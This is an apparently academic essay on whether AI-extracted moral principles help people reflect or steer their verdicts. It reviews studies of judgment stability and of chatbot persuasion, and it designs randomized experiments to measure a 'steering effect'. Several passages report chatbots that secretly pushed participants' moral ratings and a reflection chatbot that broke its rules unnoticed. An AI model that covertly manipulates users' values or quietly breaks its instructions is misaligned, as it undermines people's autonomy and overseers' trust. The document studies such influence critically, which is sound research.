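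No chain described here had a person revise her moral verdicts in response to principles induced from them. Kalish's human participants learned functions, and Glickman and Sharot's made perceptual, emotional and social judgments. Zhu and Griffiths, Cui and Yu, and Perez and colleagues used chains of language models, and Perez and colleagues suggest networks of people and models for future work. The pilot and experiments on pairs of equivalent moral cases were closest in subject, but their participants judged the cases only twice and never saw a principle.

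In the illustration, 72% of the eventual drift away from C happens in the first two rounds, so a moral chain of four or five sessions with the same people should be enough to reveal a pull of that size. A single round would show only that people moved, which is consistent with both mathematical models.

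## How long the effect of endorsing a principle lasts

Suppose Ana calls the lie to the patient wrong, accepts S anyway, and a week later calls the same lie permissible. Accepting S may have changed her mind in a way that lasted, but some people change their verdicts within a week without reading any principle, and Ana could be one of them.

### How much verdicts move without a principle

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the stories harder to recognise.

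| | First to second round (288 people) | Second to third round (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of ratings | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% | 12% |
| Average size of a change | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Between the first two rounds, 54% of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma. The rate varied by dilemma, from 8% for the surgeon in Transplant to 20% for a case about diverting poisonous gas. Thoughtful people disagree about the patient's case, so Ana's verdict on it may be among the less stable ones.

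In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a Duke University master's thesis that uses the same data, Rehren (2020) found little sign that people had good reasons for changing their minds. Shifts in the first week predicted shifts in the opposite direction in the second, with a slope of −0.39. If each rating were a fixed opinion plus random noise, the slope would be −0.5, because an unusually high rating in the middle round raises the first shift and lowers the second by the same amount. If people had changed their minds permanently, the slope would be about 0. So most of the movement was probably temporary. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a fifth of the crossings.

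Rehren also compared the dilemmas with general moral statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Over two and a half years, between 13% and 20% of people's answers to such statements crossed the midpoint of the scale, depending on the topic. That is hardly more than for the dilemmas over a week. The questions and scales differed, but this instability seems to be there from the start and doesn't seem to grow much. Since agreement with general statements is also unstable, Ana's acceptance of S could change by itself too.

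Measuring any lasting effect of S therefore requires a control group. If 100 people call the lie to the patient wrong, and their verdicts are as unstable as those in the dilemmas, roughly 14 will call it permissible a week later even without accepting S. If 30 do so after accepting S, the effect of S is about 16 percentage points. The control group has to judge the same cases on the same days and start with similar verdicts, since people who start near one end of a scale can mostly move only towards the other. Several diagnostic cases would also give a steadier result than one, because some of the noise averages out.

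### How an endorsement could shape later verdicts

The simplest mechanism is commitment. Ana has agreed to S, and condemning the lie to the patient would contradict that principle. Commitment should affect her judgment only when she remembers agreeing and sees that S applies, and the effect should be stronger if other people know she agreed.

S could also influence her because it is easy to remember. It is one short sentence, while her own reasons for judging the relative and the customer may be vague impressions that she never put into words. When a new case comes up, S would come to mind first, even if she had only read it or had rejected it.

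The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as they learn about other people's. On this account, Ana remembers accepting S and concludes that preventing suffering matters a great deal to her. Her verdicts could then change in cases that S doesn't mention, such as whether to keep a painful secret.

Finally, endorsing S could lead her to notice suffering first in each new case, even when she doesn't remember S. This effect might outlast the others, because each case she reads this way gives her more practice.

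Her four original verdicts already agree with S, so on those cases an effect would mostly show up as fewer spontaneous changes.

| Mechanism | New cases | Her four original cases | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Verdicts shift where she sees that S applies | More stable, because a change would contradict S | Withdrawing her endorsement |
| Recall of the wording | Verdicts shift most in cases that resemble the wording | Little change if she remembers her old answers | Forgetting the sentence |
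| Inference from having agreed | Verdicts shift even in cases about suffering that involve no lie or promise | More stable, with more confidence that S was her reason | Learning that she would have agreed to C as well |
| Reading cases in the terms of S | Verdicts shift even when she doesn't think of S | The same verdicts, with more mention of suffering when she explains them | Practice with a different principle |

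A follow-up would miss most of this if it repeated only the original cases. It should also include new diagnostic cases, with and without lies, and ask Ana for her reasons before reminding her of S.

### False answers a week later

The best evidence that accepting a view as one's own can have lasting effects comes from research on choice blindness. In the 2018 experiments, Strandberg and colleagues used a tablet to move some of the participants' political answers across the scale, as in the 2019 study. Half of the participants only read the altered answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. Participants rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The first experiment had 140 participants and the replication had 232.

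On the 100-point scale, answers that the software had left alone barely moved on average. In the first experiment, the altered answers moved 12.8 points further towards the false position than the unaltered ones within minutes, and were still 4.6 points further a week later. In the replication, the differences were 12.1 and 7.3 points. These averages include the alterations that people noticed and corrected, about half of the total.

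The shift was larger for the changes that people accepted. In the combined data, people who had only read out the answer showed a shift of about 20 points after a few minutes and 10 after a week, compared with about 30 and 20 for those who had explained it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons strengthens the effect. That is plausible, but explaining also led people to correct more of the changes (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so the people who still accepted a change may have been easier to move. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no reliable difference to how far people moved.

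How long people spent explaining an accepted answer didn't predict how far they moved either. Among people who corrected the answer, however, those who took longer moved slightly more towards the false position. The researchers had the impression that these people often began by arguing for that position, then backtracked. If so, Ana could argue for S, reject it, and still lean towards it a little. But people who hesitated may also have been less sure of their views to begin with.

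Strandberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people infer their attitudes from what they believe they answered. They also suggest that people may average the original and false records of their opinion, which fits the finding that people's answers shifted about half as far as the software had moved them. Ana has no earlier rating of S to average with her acceptance, so the effect on her could be larger, unless her verdicts on particular cases limit it.

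### Calculating a half-life

A half-life makes it easier to compare effects that researchers measured after different delays. If an effect fades exponentially, it loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time:

*E(t) = E₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)*

Here *E₀* is the effect at the start, *E(t)* is the effect after *t* days, and *h* is the half-life. Suppose that accepting S moves people's ratings by 10 points at once and that 4 points remain a week later, both net of a control group. Then

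*h = 7 × ln 2 / ln(10/4) = 5.3 days*

The effect would be down to 1.6 points after two weeks and 0.3 after four.

Ignoring the control group could change the half-life estimate considerably. If the control group's ratings had drifted 2 points in the same direction during the week, the raw shift would be 6 points and the half-life would appear to be 9.5 days.

Two measurements also aren't enough to tell whether the decay is exponential. Perhaps 3.5 of the 10 points are permanent and the other 6.5 fade with a half-life of about two days. That would also leave 4 points after a week, but 3.5 after four weeks instead of the 0.3 expected from exponential decay. A designer who wants to know the effect after a month therefore has to measure it then.

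### Conversations with language models

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that personalised conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Later studies have tested how long political persuasion lasts. However, *Talk2AI* (2026), which introduces a dataset of repeated conversations, notes that researchers often measure attitudes only once, right after a single conversation.

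In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political statements with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated their attitudes again after five to ten months (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

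The table converts these results, and those from the false answers, into half-lives.

| Source of the effect | At once | Later | Delay | Half-life if decay is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, first experiment | 12.8 points | 4.6 points | 6 days | 4 days |
| False answers, replication | 12.1 points | 7.3 points | 7 days | 9 days |
| Political conversation with GPT-4o | 100% | 36–42% | 1 month | About 3 weeks |
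| Persuasion by AI in the 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | About 10 months | 3 to 4 months |

The half-life gets longer as the delay increases, as it would if effects fell steeply at first and then levelled off. At the rate implied by the one-month follow-up, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but the 2026 study found about 15%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, topics and participants. Still, a designer who measured S after a week and assumed exponential decay would probably underestimate how much remains after a year. What remains may be small, since the margin of error on the AI's 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

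Lasting effects may not extend to people's actions. In another part of the 2026 study, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to donate to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation led by an AI raised people's intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that their beliefs could be wrong) by 0.41 standard deviations relative to a control group. The difference was the same two weeks later, though with 400 participants, the margin of error allows for about half the effect to have faded. A general attitude towards one's own beliefs may also last longer than an opinion on a single issue, which people hear arguments about all the time.

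### A two-week study of moral verdicts

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the follow-up closest to Ana's situation. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, for example a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating, and in the other four it made small talk. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 rated them once more two weeks later.

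When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 after two weeks. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 after two weeks, although that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of acts the chatbot hadn't discussed hardly changed on average. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even strengthened, but the further change during the two weeks was not statistically significant.

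The bigger difficulty is that the chatbot always moved ratings towards the middle of the scale, lowering those above 5 and raising those below it. Random drift also moves ratings towards the middle. The control average doesn't show this drift, because high ratings that fall cancel out low ratings that rise. When Teng and colleagues analysed high and low control ratings separately, the high ones had fallen significantly during the two weeks after the session, and the low ones had tended to rise. The ratings that the chatbot had changed stayed about the same over those two weeks.

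The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. I think it shows that the net effect shrank, because the control ratings moved towards the persuaded ones. Some of the effect may well have survived, but they don't report the size of the remaining gap, so we can't calculate a half-life.

Teng and colleagues also asked participants how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The chatbot's overall influence on these answers was small at first and undetectable after two weeks. If it had changed how people saw the acts, their views on punishment would probably have changed as well. Teng and colleagues reply that they had instructed the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment. People may also have remembered the new rating without having changed their view of the act. Participants didn't rate any new acts, which would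 have helped to settle this.

### Lasting influence and lasting learning

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expect changes of mind that people make for good reasons to last, and use this expectation to test whether reasons explain the instability they found. But a lasting change was not necessarily made for good reasons. In the first of the 2018 experiments, 41% of the false answers that people accepted were still on the wrong side of the scale a week later, compared with 12% of the answers that the software had not altered. In the replication, the figures were 47% and 17%. These people had seen a false record of their own opinions, not new information about schools or the environment, and some had then thought of arguments for the false answers.

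Strandberg and colleagues don't regard this as irrational, since people were updating their beliefs on what looked like good evidence about themselves. The same defence would apply to Ana if she took all of S, including what it implies about the patient, as something she had learned about herself. She could reasonably adopt a view that came from neither her nor the evidence, and keep it for months.

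A short-lived effect can still be worthwhile. S might help Ana see that she had been ignoring her relative's fear, even if she forgets this within a month. People who judged Transplant still rated the utilitarian principle lower six hours later, and that change may have been an improvement even if it didn't last until the following week.

Software can also make an effect last by repeating it. Suppose that each reminder of S moves Ana 10 points towards it and that 40% of her total shift remains a week later, as in the half-life example. With weekly reminders, and assuming the shifts add up, her shift would level off at about 17 points just after each reminder and 7 just before the next one. A designer who checked every week would find a stable shift, even though it would almost disappear within a month after the reminders stopped.

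## Experiments that tell help with reflection from influence by the model

When someone changes a verdict after reading an induced principle, the principle may have helped them think, or the model may have persuaded them. An experiment could separate the two by inducing a principle from each person's verdicts, showing it to them, recording what they revise, and comparing them with people who never saw a principle. Nobody appears to have run this experiment yet. Existing studies test the steps separately, although two combine most of them.

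### Two studies that come close

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports the larger of the two experiments. The 450 participants read 20 pairs of actions from everyday moral dilemmas and chose the more "ethical or understandable" action in each pair. A language model had already written reasons for choosing such actions and condensed them into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The researchers randomly split the participants into three groups. After each choice, two groups saw three statements about what it implied, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change its strength on a five-step scale. The third group only made choices.

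Participants' reactions to the statements helped the software predict their choices. Compared with a version that used the choices alone, accuracy on held-out choices rose by 4.5 points in the keep-or-remove group and by 2.3 points in the group with the scale, but with settings that the researchers tuned afterwards. With the settings used during the experiment, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points, and the smaller one could be due to chance. Participants also preferred the profile of themselves that used their reactions.

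In a parallel study about films, people in the keep-or-remove group preferred that profile even more strongly, although it predicted their choices no better than the other one. People can therefore like a description of themselves for reasons other than its accuracy, so an experiment on the loop shouldn't use their approval as its main measure.

All three preregistered tests compare two models of the same person, so they don't show whether the statements changed what people chose. Someone who has just confirmed that she prioritises moral integrity may pick the honest option next time, which would also make her easier to predict. Wojtowicz and colleagues have released their data, so someone could still check for this by using the group that only made choices as the comparison. Their simulations are a little reassuring, because simulated participants with fixed preferences produced gains of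 3.7 and 5.7 points on the dilemmas, which shows that gains of that size don't require influence.

The second study has no control group, but its participants could go back and change their verdicts. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked 21 people to watch a simulated agent move among four orchards and say whether it behaved respectfully, and why. GPT-4 Turbo then guessed what each person's judgments depended on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other things to consider, such as whether the agent picked up garbage. Seven of the 21 then chose to reassess the scenes. In another study in the paper, about which people a self-driving car should spare, one of nine did.

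Everyone then labelled 50 further scenes. On a test set of 20, a model with the whole conversation reached 68% accuracy on respect, against 59% for a model with only the explanations people gave before they saw the guess. On the car dilemmas, the figures were 65% and 53%. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps a system capture people's values.

But people labelled the test scenes after the conversation, so the model given the whole conversation would also do better if the conversation had changed their minds. Several said in interviews that it had, and two of them had come to think about respect in new ways. If someone started to care about garbage because GPT-4 Turbo mentioned it, the model would score better by predicting an opinion it had supplied. Almost nobody in the car study revised anything, so changed minds are a less likely explanation there, and the model may just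 have had more information.

### Opposite descriptions, assigned at random

A cleaner test of influence randomly gives people opposite descriptions of themselves. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) did this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, where participants decided which of two patients should get a donor kidney. One patient always had the longer life expectancy and the other always had more dependents, so each decision showed which factor the participant put first. Before deciding, participants answered questions, supposedly so that an AI could assess them. The researchers then gave some of them false feedback, telling them at random that they cared more about life expectancy or more about dependents. A control group got no feedback.

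The table shows how often people chose the patient with the longer life expectancy. The last column is the gap between the two assessments, which Chan and colleagues did not test.

| Source of the assessment | No assessment | "Life expectancy" | "Dependents" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, second experiment | 45% | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| AI, second experiment, people first said whether they agreed | 45% | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
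| AI, third experiment | 40% | 45% | 42% | 3 points |
| "Expert psychologists", third experiment | 40% | 60% | 42% | 18 points |

Each gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, judging by the spread of answers within subgroups. The AI's assessments may have had a modest effect or none, but the psychologists' assessment in favour of life expectancy clearly had an effect.

In the first experiment, 91 people made ten decisions, saw the random assessment, and then made the same ten decisions again. Their choices barely changed. This is encouraging for Ana, who also judges cases before she reads anything. But the ten decisions were very similar, and Chan and colleagues suspect that people had settled on a rule by the end. Ana's four cases are quite different from one another, and she has no rule yet.

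The second experiment also shows how easily an analysis could exaggerate the influence of an assessment. Of the people who had to say whether they agreed with their random assessment, about seven in ten did. Those who agreed that they cared about life expectancy chose on that basis 69% of the time, compared with 34% for those who agreed that they cared about dependents, a gap of 35 points. Among everyone who had to answer the question, whether they agreed or not, the gap was 7 points. Most of the 35 points came from people agreeing with descriptions that already suited them. A designer who compared only those who accepted S with those who accepted C would likewise find a large difference even if neither principle had influenced anyone.

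In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people judged a set of moral dilemmas alone, discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot a week later, and judged the original set again two weeks after that. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued either from duties or from consequences, which is the contrast the loop needs. Participants' judgments moved toward the view their chatbot was programmed to argue. But neither chatbot had derived its principle from the participant's verdicts, so people could tell that they were hearing someone else's view. S and C are harder to resist because both fit what Ana has already said.

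### Six groups and what each comparison identifies

A full experiment could start by having everyone judge the same cases. For each person, the software would find two principles that fit her judgments equally well and a diagnostic case that she hasn't judged yet. It would then randomly assign her to one of six groups and later give her new cases, including the diagnostic one. For Ana, the principles are S and C, and the diagnostic case is the patient who asks for the truth.

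| Group | What the person sees | Most useful comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principle | An unrelated task of the same length | Her own earlier verdicts | Ordinary drift |
| Own principle | S, introduced as what her answers suggest | No principle | Everything that showing S does, helpful or not |
| Equally fitting alternative | C, introduced in the same words | Own principle | How far her verdicts depend on the model's choice between S and C |
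| Another person's principle | A principle from a stranger's verdicts, introduced as hers | No principle | How far she follows a principle because the software says it is hers |
| Self-written principle | Her own verdicts and a blank box | Own principle | What the model adds to thinking alone |
| Own principle, unattributed | S, introduced as a principle that some people hold | Own principle | The effect of telling her that S is hers |

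The group without a principle needs a task that takes about as long as reading and answering S. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a suitable design. Participants judged a dilemma and rated their confidence, saw how other people had judged it, and then judged it again. The control group picked a topic from a list instead of seeing other people's judgments. A chat with a language model would be a bad choice for this task. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's priorities shifted for a while towards their personal interests even though the researchers' prompt named no values and barred the model from advocating values, recommending an action or settling the dilemma.

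Repeating a few cases within one session also helps. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 1,227 people chose between kidney patients in five sessions, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Someone who contradicts herself within a session is probably guessing or not paying attention. If her answers are consistent within each session but differ between sessions, she may have changed her mind.

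Many people will accept a stranger's principle as their own. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants found made-up AI predictions about their own behaviour convincing, about as convincing as made-up predictions from a personality test. The experiment would show whether a stranger's principle also changes people's verdicts. If it changes them as much as their own principle does, then how well a principle fits their verdicts doesn't matter, and the loop works by telling people who they are.

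The group that writes its own principles is the hardest to interpret. Some people will leave the box empty or write "it depends", and the analysis should keep them, because removing them would leave a group of unusually articulate people to compare with everyone else. A principle from the model also differs from a self-written one in several ways, since it is probably better worded and takes less effort to get. But a designer who wants to justify using a model at all has to show that it works better than asking people to write their own principles.

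### The steering effect

The most informative comparison is between S and C. The steering effect is the difference in later verdicts caused by which of two equally fitting principles a person read:

*steering effect = P(permits the lie | read S) − P(permits the lie | read C)*

Suppose 600 people gave the same four verdicts as Ana and were randomly assigned to three groups of 200.

| Group | Permit the lie to the patient |
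|---|---|
| Read S | 62% |
| No principle | 55% |
| Read C | 48% |

The steering effect is 62 − 48 = 14 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people, is

*√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) = 0.049*

or about 4.9 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true effect probably lies between 4 and 24 points. A gap this large would come up by chance less than once in a hundred experiments if S and C had the same effect.

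Comparing S only with no principle would have missed this. That difference is 7 points with the same standard error, so it could easily be chance. An experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while 200 in each are enough for the 14-point gap between S and C. Most designers would probably think first of comparing the loop with no principle, and could conclude that it hardly influences anyone.

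People discovering views they already held can't explain the gap between S and C. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so about the same share of each would have excused the lie before reading anything. If the principles only brought out what people already thought, those shares would still be about equal afterwards. A gap of 14 points means that at least 14% of people would permit the lie after reading S and condemn it after reading C. None of them can have held both views beforehand, so for each of them at least one of the two answers is not a discovery.

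S may still have helped some of them. Suppose Bea has always excused lies that spare people pain, but would have hastily condemned this one. S reminds her of her own view and C doesn't, so she adds to the steering effect even though S described her correctly. The experiment can't distinguish her from someone who had no view about the patient and took one from S. It does show that, for people like them, the answer depends on which sentence the software happened to show. The software can't determine which sentence is right, because both fit the person's case judgments.

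A steering effect close to zero wouldn't prove that there was no influence. S and C both excuse some lies, so reading either might make lying in general seem more acceptable. Both groups would then differ from the group that read nothing, but not from each other. Opposite reactions can also cancel out. In the kidney experiment, people who disagreed with their assessment tended to choose against it.

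Nobody can measure how Ana changes her mind about the patient, because asking her about him first would break the tie between S and C. The experiment can therefore only estimate an average effect across groups. Using several diagnostic cases per person would make the estimate more precise. With four cases whose answers correlate at 0.3, the standard error falls from 4.9 to about 3.4 points. In a real experiment, people would give different verdicts and so get different pairs of principles. The researchers would pick one principle from each pair, count how often the person sides with it, and compare people who read that principle with people who read its rival.

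### Describing people and changing them

An experiment also needs to measure how well the principle described people before they read it. The software can hold back some of the verdicts each person gave at the start and write the principle from the rest. If the principle predicts the held-back verdicts, it has captured something about that person. The study of respectful behaviour lacks this measurement because people labelled all the test scenes after the conversation.

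Suppose that the induced principles predict 70% of people's held-back verdicts, and 82% of their verdicts on similar new cases after they read the principles. For a second group, the software writes principles but never shows them, and these predict 70% of verdicts before an unrelated task and 69% afterwards. The 70% measures how well the principles describe the judgments people already made. The 12-point rise in the first group, plus the 1-point fall in the second, gives 13 points as the measure of how far reading the principles moved people towards them. A company that reported only the 82% would be counting this influence as accuracy.

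Several models should extract the principles, with each person randomly assigned to one model. If people's later verdicts differ depending on the model, the difference comes from the model and not from the people. Two models might also happen to produce a pair of principles that fit a person's judgments equally well, which would make the steering effect easier to measure.

The researchers could then tell a random half of the participants how the software chose the principle: "Two principles fit your answers equally well, and we picked this one at random." If the steering effect shrinks among these people, designers can reduce the influence with this disclosure. Anyone who compares S and C side by side should see them without labels, as participants saw their value charts in Yun and colleagues' study. A second session a few weeks later, with new diagnostic cases and no reminder of the principle,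 would show how much of the effect remains after ordinary drift.

These checks mostly look for influence, so the researchers also have to say in advance what would count as help. The obvious measure is greater consistency on pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant details. But influence can easily produce consistency too, since someone who applies S to everything will be perfectly consistent, and so will someone who applies C to everything. A rise in consistency would count as help if it occurred whichever model wrote the principle, without a large steering effect.

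| | Small steering effect | Large steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| **More consistent than with no principle** | People sort out their own views | People apply whichever principle they read |
| **No more consistent** | The loop does little | People move without becoming more coherent |

Other possible signs of help with reflection are that people get better at rejecting a principle that contradicts their held-back verdicts, that they can name a case where the principle fails, and that their verdicts vary less from week to week than those of people who read nothing. Steadier verdicts are the weakest sign because the model's influence can also last. The researchers should commit to a short list of measures before they collect any data. With ten independent measures and no real effects, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

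### Where the experiment could go wrong

The design depends on S and C fitting equally well, and the extracting model is a poor judge of that because it wrote them. A model also often interprets the same rule differently on a second reading. A better check is to give the principles and cases to people who know nothing about the experiment and ask what each principle implies about each case. The researchers would keep a pair only if most of these people agree that both principles match all of the person's verdicts but imply different verdicts on the diagnostic case. Otherwise, C might be an obviously worse description, and people shown C might ignore it for good reason.

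For some people, no such pair will exist. That is more likely after 20 verdicts than after four, and would be good news, because their verdicts would have left the model little room to choose. The researchers should report how many people they left out for this reason, and should count them as zeros in the steering effect if they want to estimate how much the loop influences its users overall. Varying the number of verdicts would also be useful, because if the effect disappears with 20, the remedy is to ask more questions.

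Participants may also try to please the researchers. Someone who reads "Your answers suggest that you think lying is acceptable when it prevents serious suffering" and then gets a question about a comforting lie can guess what the researchers are looking for. Asking her afterwards whether she felt influenced isn't a reliable check. Teng and colleagues found that participants didn't notice that one of their chatbots was trying to persuade them, and rated it no more convincing than the control chatbot. It would be better to hide the diagnostic case among unrelated questions in a later session. The researchers could also tell some participants that they expect people to follow the principle, and others that they expect people to depart from it. If these hints hardly change the answers, the wish to please probably can't explain a gap of 14 points.

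The extracting model may also fail to follow its instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an audit of a reflection chatbot used in a randomised trial. The chatbot could break some of its rules in nearly every conversation without anyone noticing, because the output didn't show it. The paper recommends writing rules that researchers can check against the transcripts, and then checking them. In this experiment, "present the principle without arguing for it" would be such a rule. If the model added a sentence in praise of S but not of C, the praise could account for part of the measured steering effect.

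A good human conversation partner also influences people, so an effect of 14 points may not be specific to the software. There is little evidence on this. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their verdict on a trolley dilemma after a language model argued against it, but no group heard counterarguments from a person. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared people who worked through moral tasks with an AI model to people who worked through them with a human. In interviews, the AI group described trying to be more rational, while the human group talked about empathy. If these accounts are accurate, both kinds of partner influence people, but in different directions.

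The experiment could include trained interviewers who read a person's verdicts and present S or C at random. Their steering effect could then be compared with the model's. If the two are equal, the loop influences each user about as much as a tutor would. The effect on a whole population would still differ, because tutors have different leanings that partly cancel out, while everyone who uses the same extracting model is exposed to the same leaning.

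Finally, some of the groups involve deception. If researchers present a stranger's principle as Ana's own, they have to tell her the truth afterwards, as Chan and colleagues did with their random assessments. Wu also debriefed the 50 people whose choices the page had swapped, and none of them asked to withdraw their data. A follow-up session makes the debriefing harder to time, because an early one would spoil the follow-up and a late one would leave people believing for weeks that a stranger's principle was theirs. It would be better to debrief the people shown a stranger's principle on the same day and leave them out of the follow-up.

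The comparison of S and C needs no deception if the introduction says only that the principle fits all four of Ana's answers, which is true. She should still see the other principle at the end. The researchers could then ask her about the patient again to see how much of the effect remains once she knows about both principles.

### Influence through good reasons

A defender of the loop could reply that it is wrong to treat the steering effect as a fault when it comes from good thinking. Suppose S makes Ana notice how much the truth would hurt the patient, and she decides for that reason that the lie is permissible. She has reflected by responding to a consideration that matters, and nobody would object if a friend had pointed it out.

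The reply is right that influence isn't always bad, and a steering effect alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. But Ana has heard only what counts in favour of S. Like a juror who hears only the prosecution, she may reason well and still reach a judgment that depends on what she was told. The model selected the reason she heard, and it could just as easily have drawn her attention to what the patient had asked for.

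Researchers can test whether people are responding to reasons by adding a seventh group that reads both S and C, with the best argument for each. This would come closer to wide reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard form. Researchers would randomize the order and which of the two the software tells each participant is hers. Everyone in the group would have the same arguments, so the gap should close if they respond to reasons. If those told that S is theirs still permit the lie 14 points more often than those told that C is, the difference comes from the label rather than the arguments.

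A further test would vary the quality of the reasons, giving some people a good argument for S and others a paragraph that only restates S at greater length. If people weigh what they read, the good argument should influence them more. The experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice by Krügel and colleagues doesn't support this, since adding an argument made the advice seem more plausible without making people more likely to follow it. But that experiment asked about a choice between one life and five, where people can supply the argument themselves. The reasons for and against lying to a patient are less obvious, so a good argument could make more difference there.

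If the gap closes when people read both principles, the level at which it closes also matters. If 55% of people in both versions of the seventh group ended up excusing the lie, the arguments would have left that share the same as it was without any principle. If 70% did, more people would excuse the lie after reading both sides than before, and a defender of the loop could fairly call that change reflection.

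## Whether informed endorsement is a good enough test of a person's values

Ana might read both S and C, with the best argument for each, and still say she believes S. That would be much better evidence of her values than a yes to S alone. It suggests a test we can call informed endorsement. A principle is one of a person's values if and only if she would accept it while knowing how the software produced it, what it implies and what the alternatives were.

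For Ana, this means knowing that another run of the software might have produced C from the same four verdicts, and that S and C lead to different verdicts about the patient who has asked for the truth.

Informed endorsement can fail as a test of a person's values because, even when informed, she might accept a principle that isn't hers or reject one that is. A designer can also only estimate whether she would accept principles she has never seen.

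Nobody can know everything that S implies, since it yields a verdict on every lie and every broken promise. Suppose Ana would reject 5% of those verdicts if she saw them. If she looks at 20 randomly chosen cases, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that she will see none of the verdicts she would reject. She would have to look at 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%. Choosing cases on which S and its rivals disagree is more efficient, but someone has to think of the rivals first.

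### The case for asking the person

People usually know better than anyone else what they care about, so if Ana sincerely says that she doesn't hold a principle, others need a good reason to insist that she does. Philosophers call this first-person authority. It is only a presumption, since the people in the Swedish park argued against opinions they had marked minutes earlier.

The main alternative is to infer values from behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could follow, from a person's instructions to moral values, and finds serious problems with following the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour equally well, just as S and C explain the same verdicts. Behaviour is also evidence only about choices that people actually face, which leaves out most emergencies.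 Ana may never meet a patient like the one in the example, but we can still ask her about his case.

The political argument for endorsement is that it makes a system legitimate. Legitimacy is one of Klingefjord and colleagues' six criteria for the values that guide an AI model, and it requires that the people affected recognise and endorse those values. Gabriel wants fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it.

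This is a good reason to get Ana's endorsement before any software acts on S. It is a weaker reason to think that S is one of her values, because people often endorse arrangements that don't express what they care about. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their own value had ended up in the moral graph, next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair. But a participant could think that without adopting the value voted wiser than her own.

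### Why the information matters

Uninformed endorsement would be too easy a test. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a philosophy blog post, criticises the view that an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view, nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken, and reflection would be pointless. Likewise, if whatever Ana accepts is automatically her value, she can't misdescribe herself, and there is nothing to learn from the loop.

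Philosophers who define a person's good by her desires have the same problem. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995), a thirsty man wants to drink from a glass but would stop wanting to if he learned that it contained poison. Many philosophers therefore use the desires a person would have if she were well informed, though Murphy (1999) shows that they disagree about what this involves. Richard Brandt, a critic of reflective equilibrium, thought that a rational desire can survive awareness of the truth. He called confronting one's desires with the relevant facts "cognitive psychotherapy", and required only established facts. Peter Railton required full information, and asked instead what the informed person would want his actual self to want.

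All of these theories replace what someone wants with what she would want. Gabriel points out that anyone who follows them has to apply a corrective filter to observed preferences, and so no longer relies on observation alone.

They also concern what is good for a person, which isn't the same as what she values. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire for it now. Eating it could still be good for him, but he doesn't like pineapple yet. Similarly, Ana might come to accept S only after learning how badly some patients take the truth. S would then be a new value for her, but the informed endorsement test counts it as hers all along.

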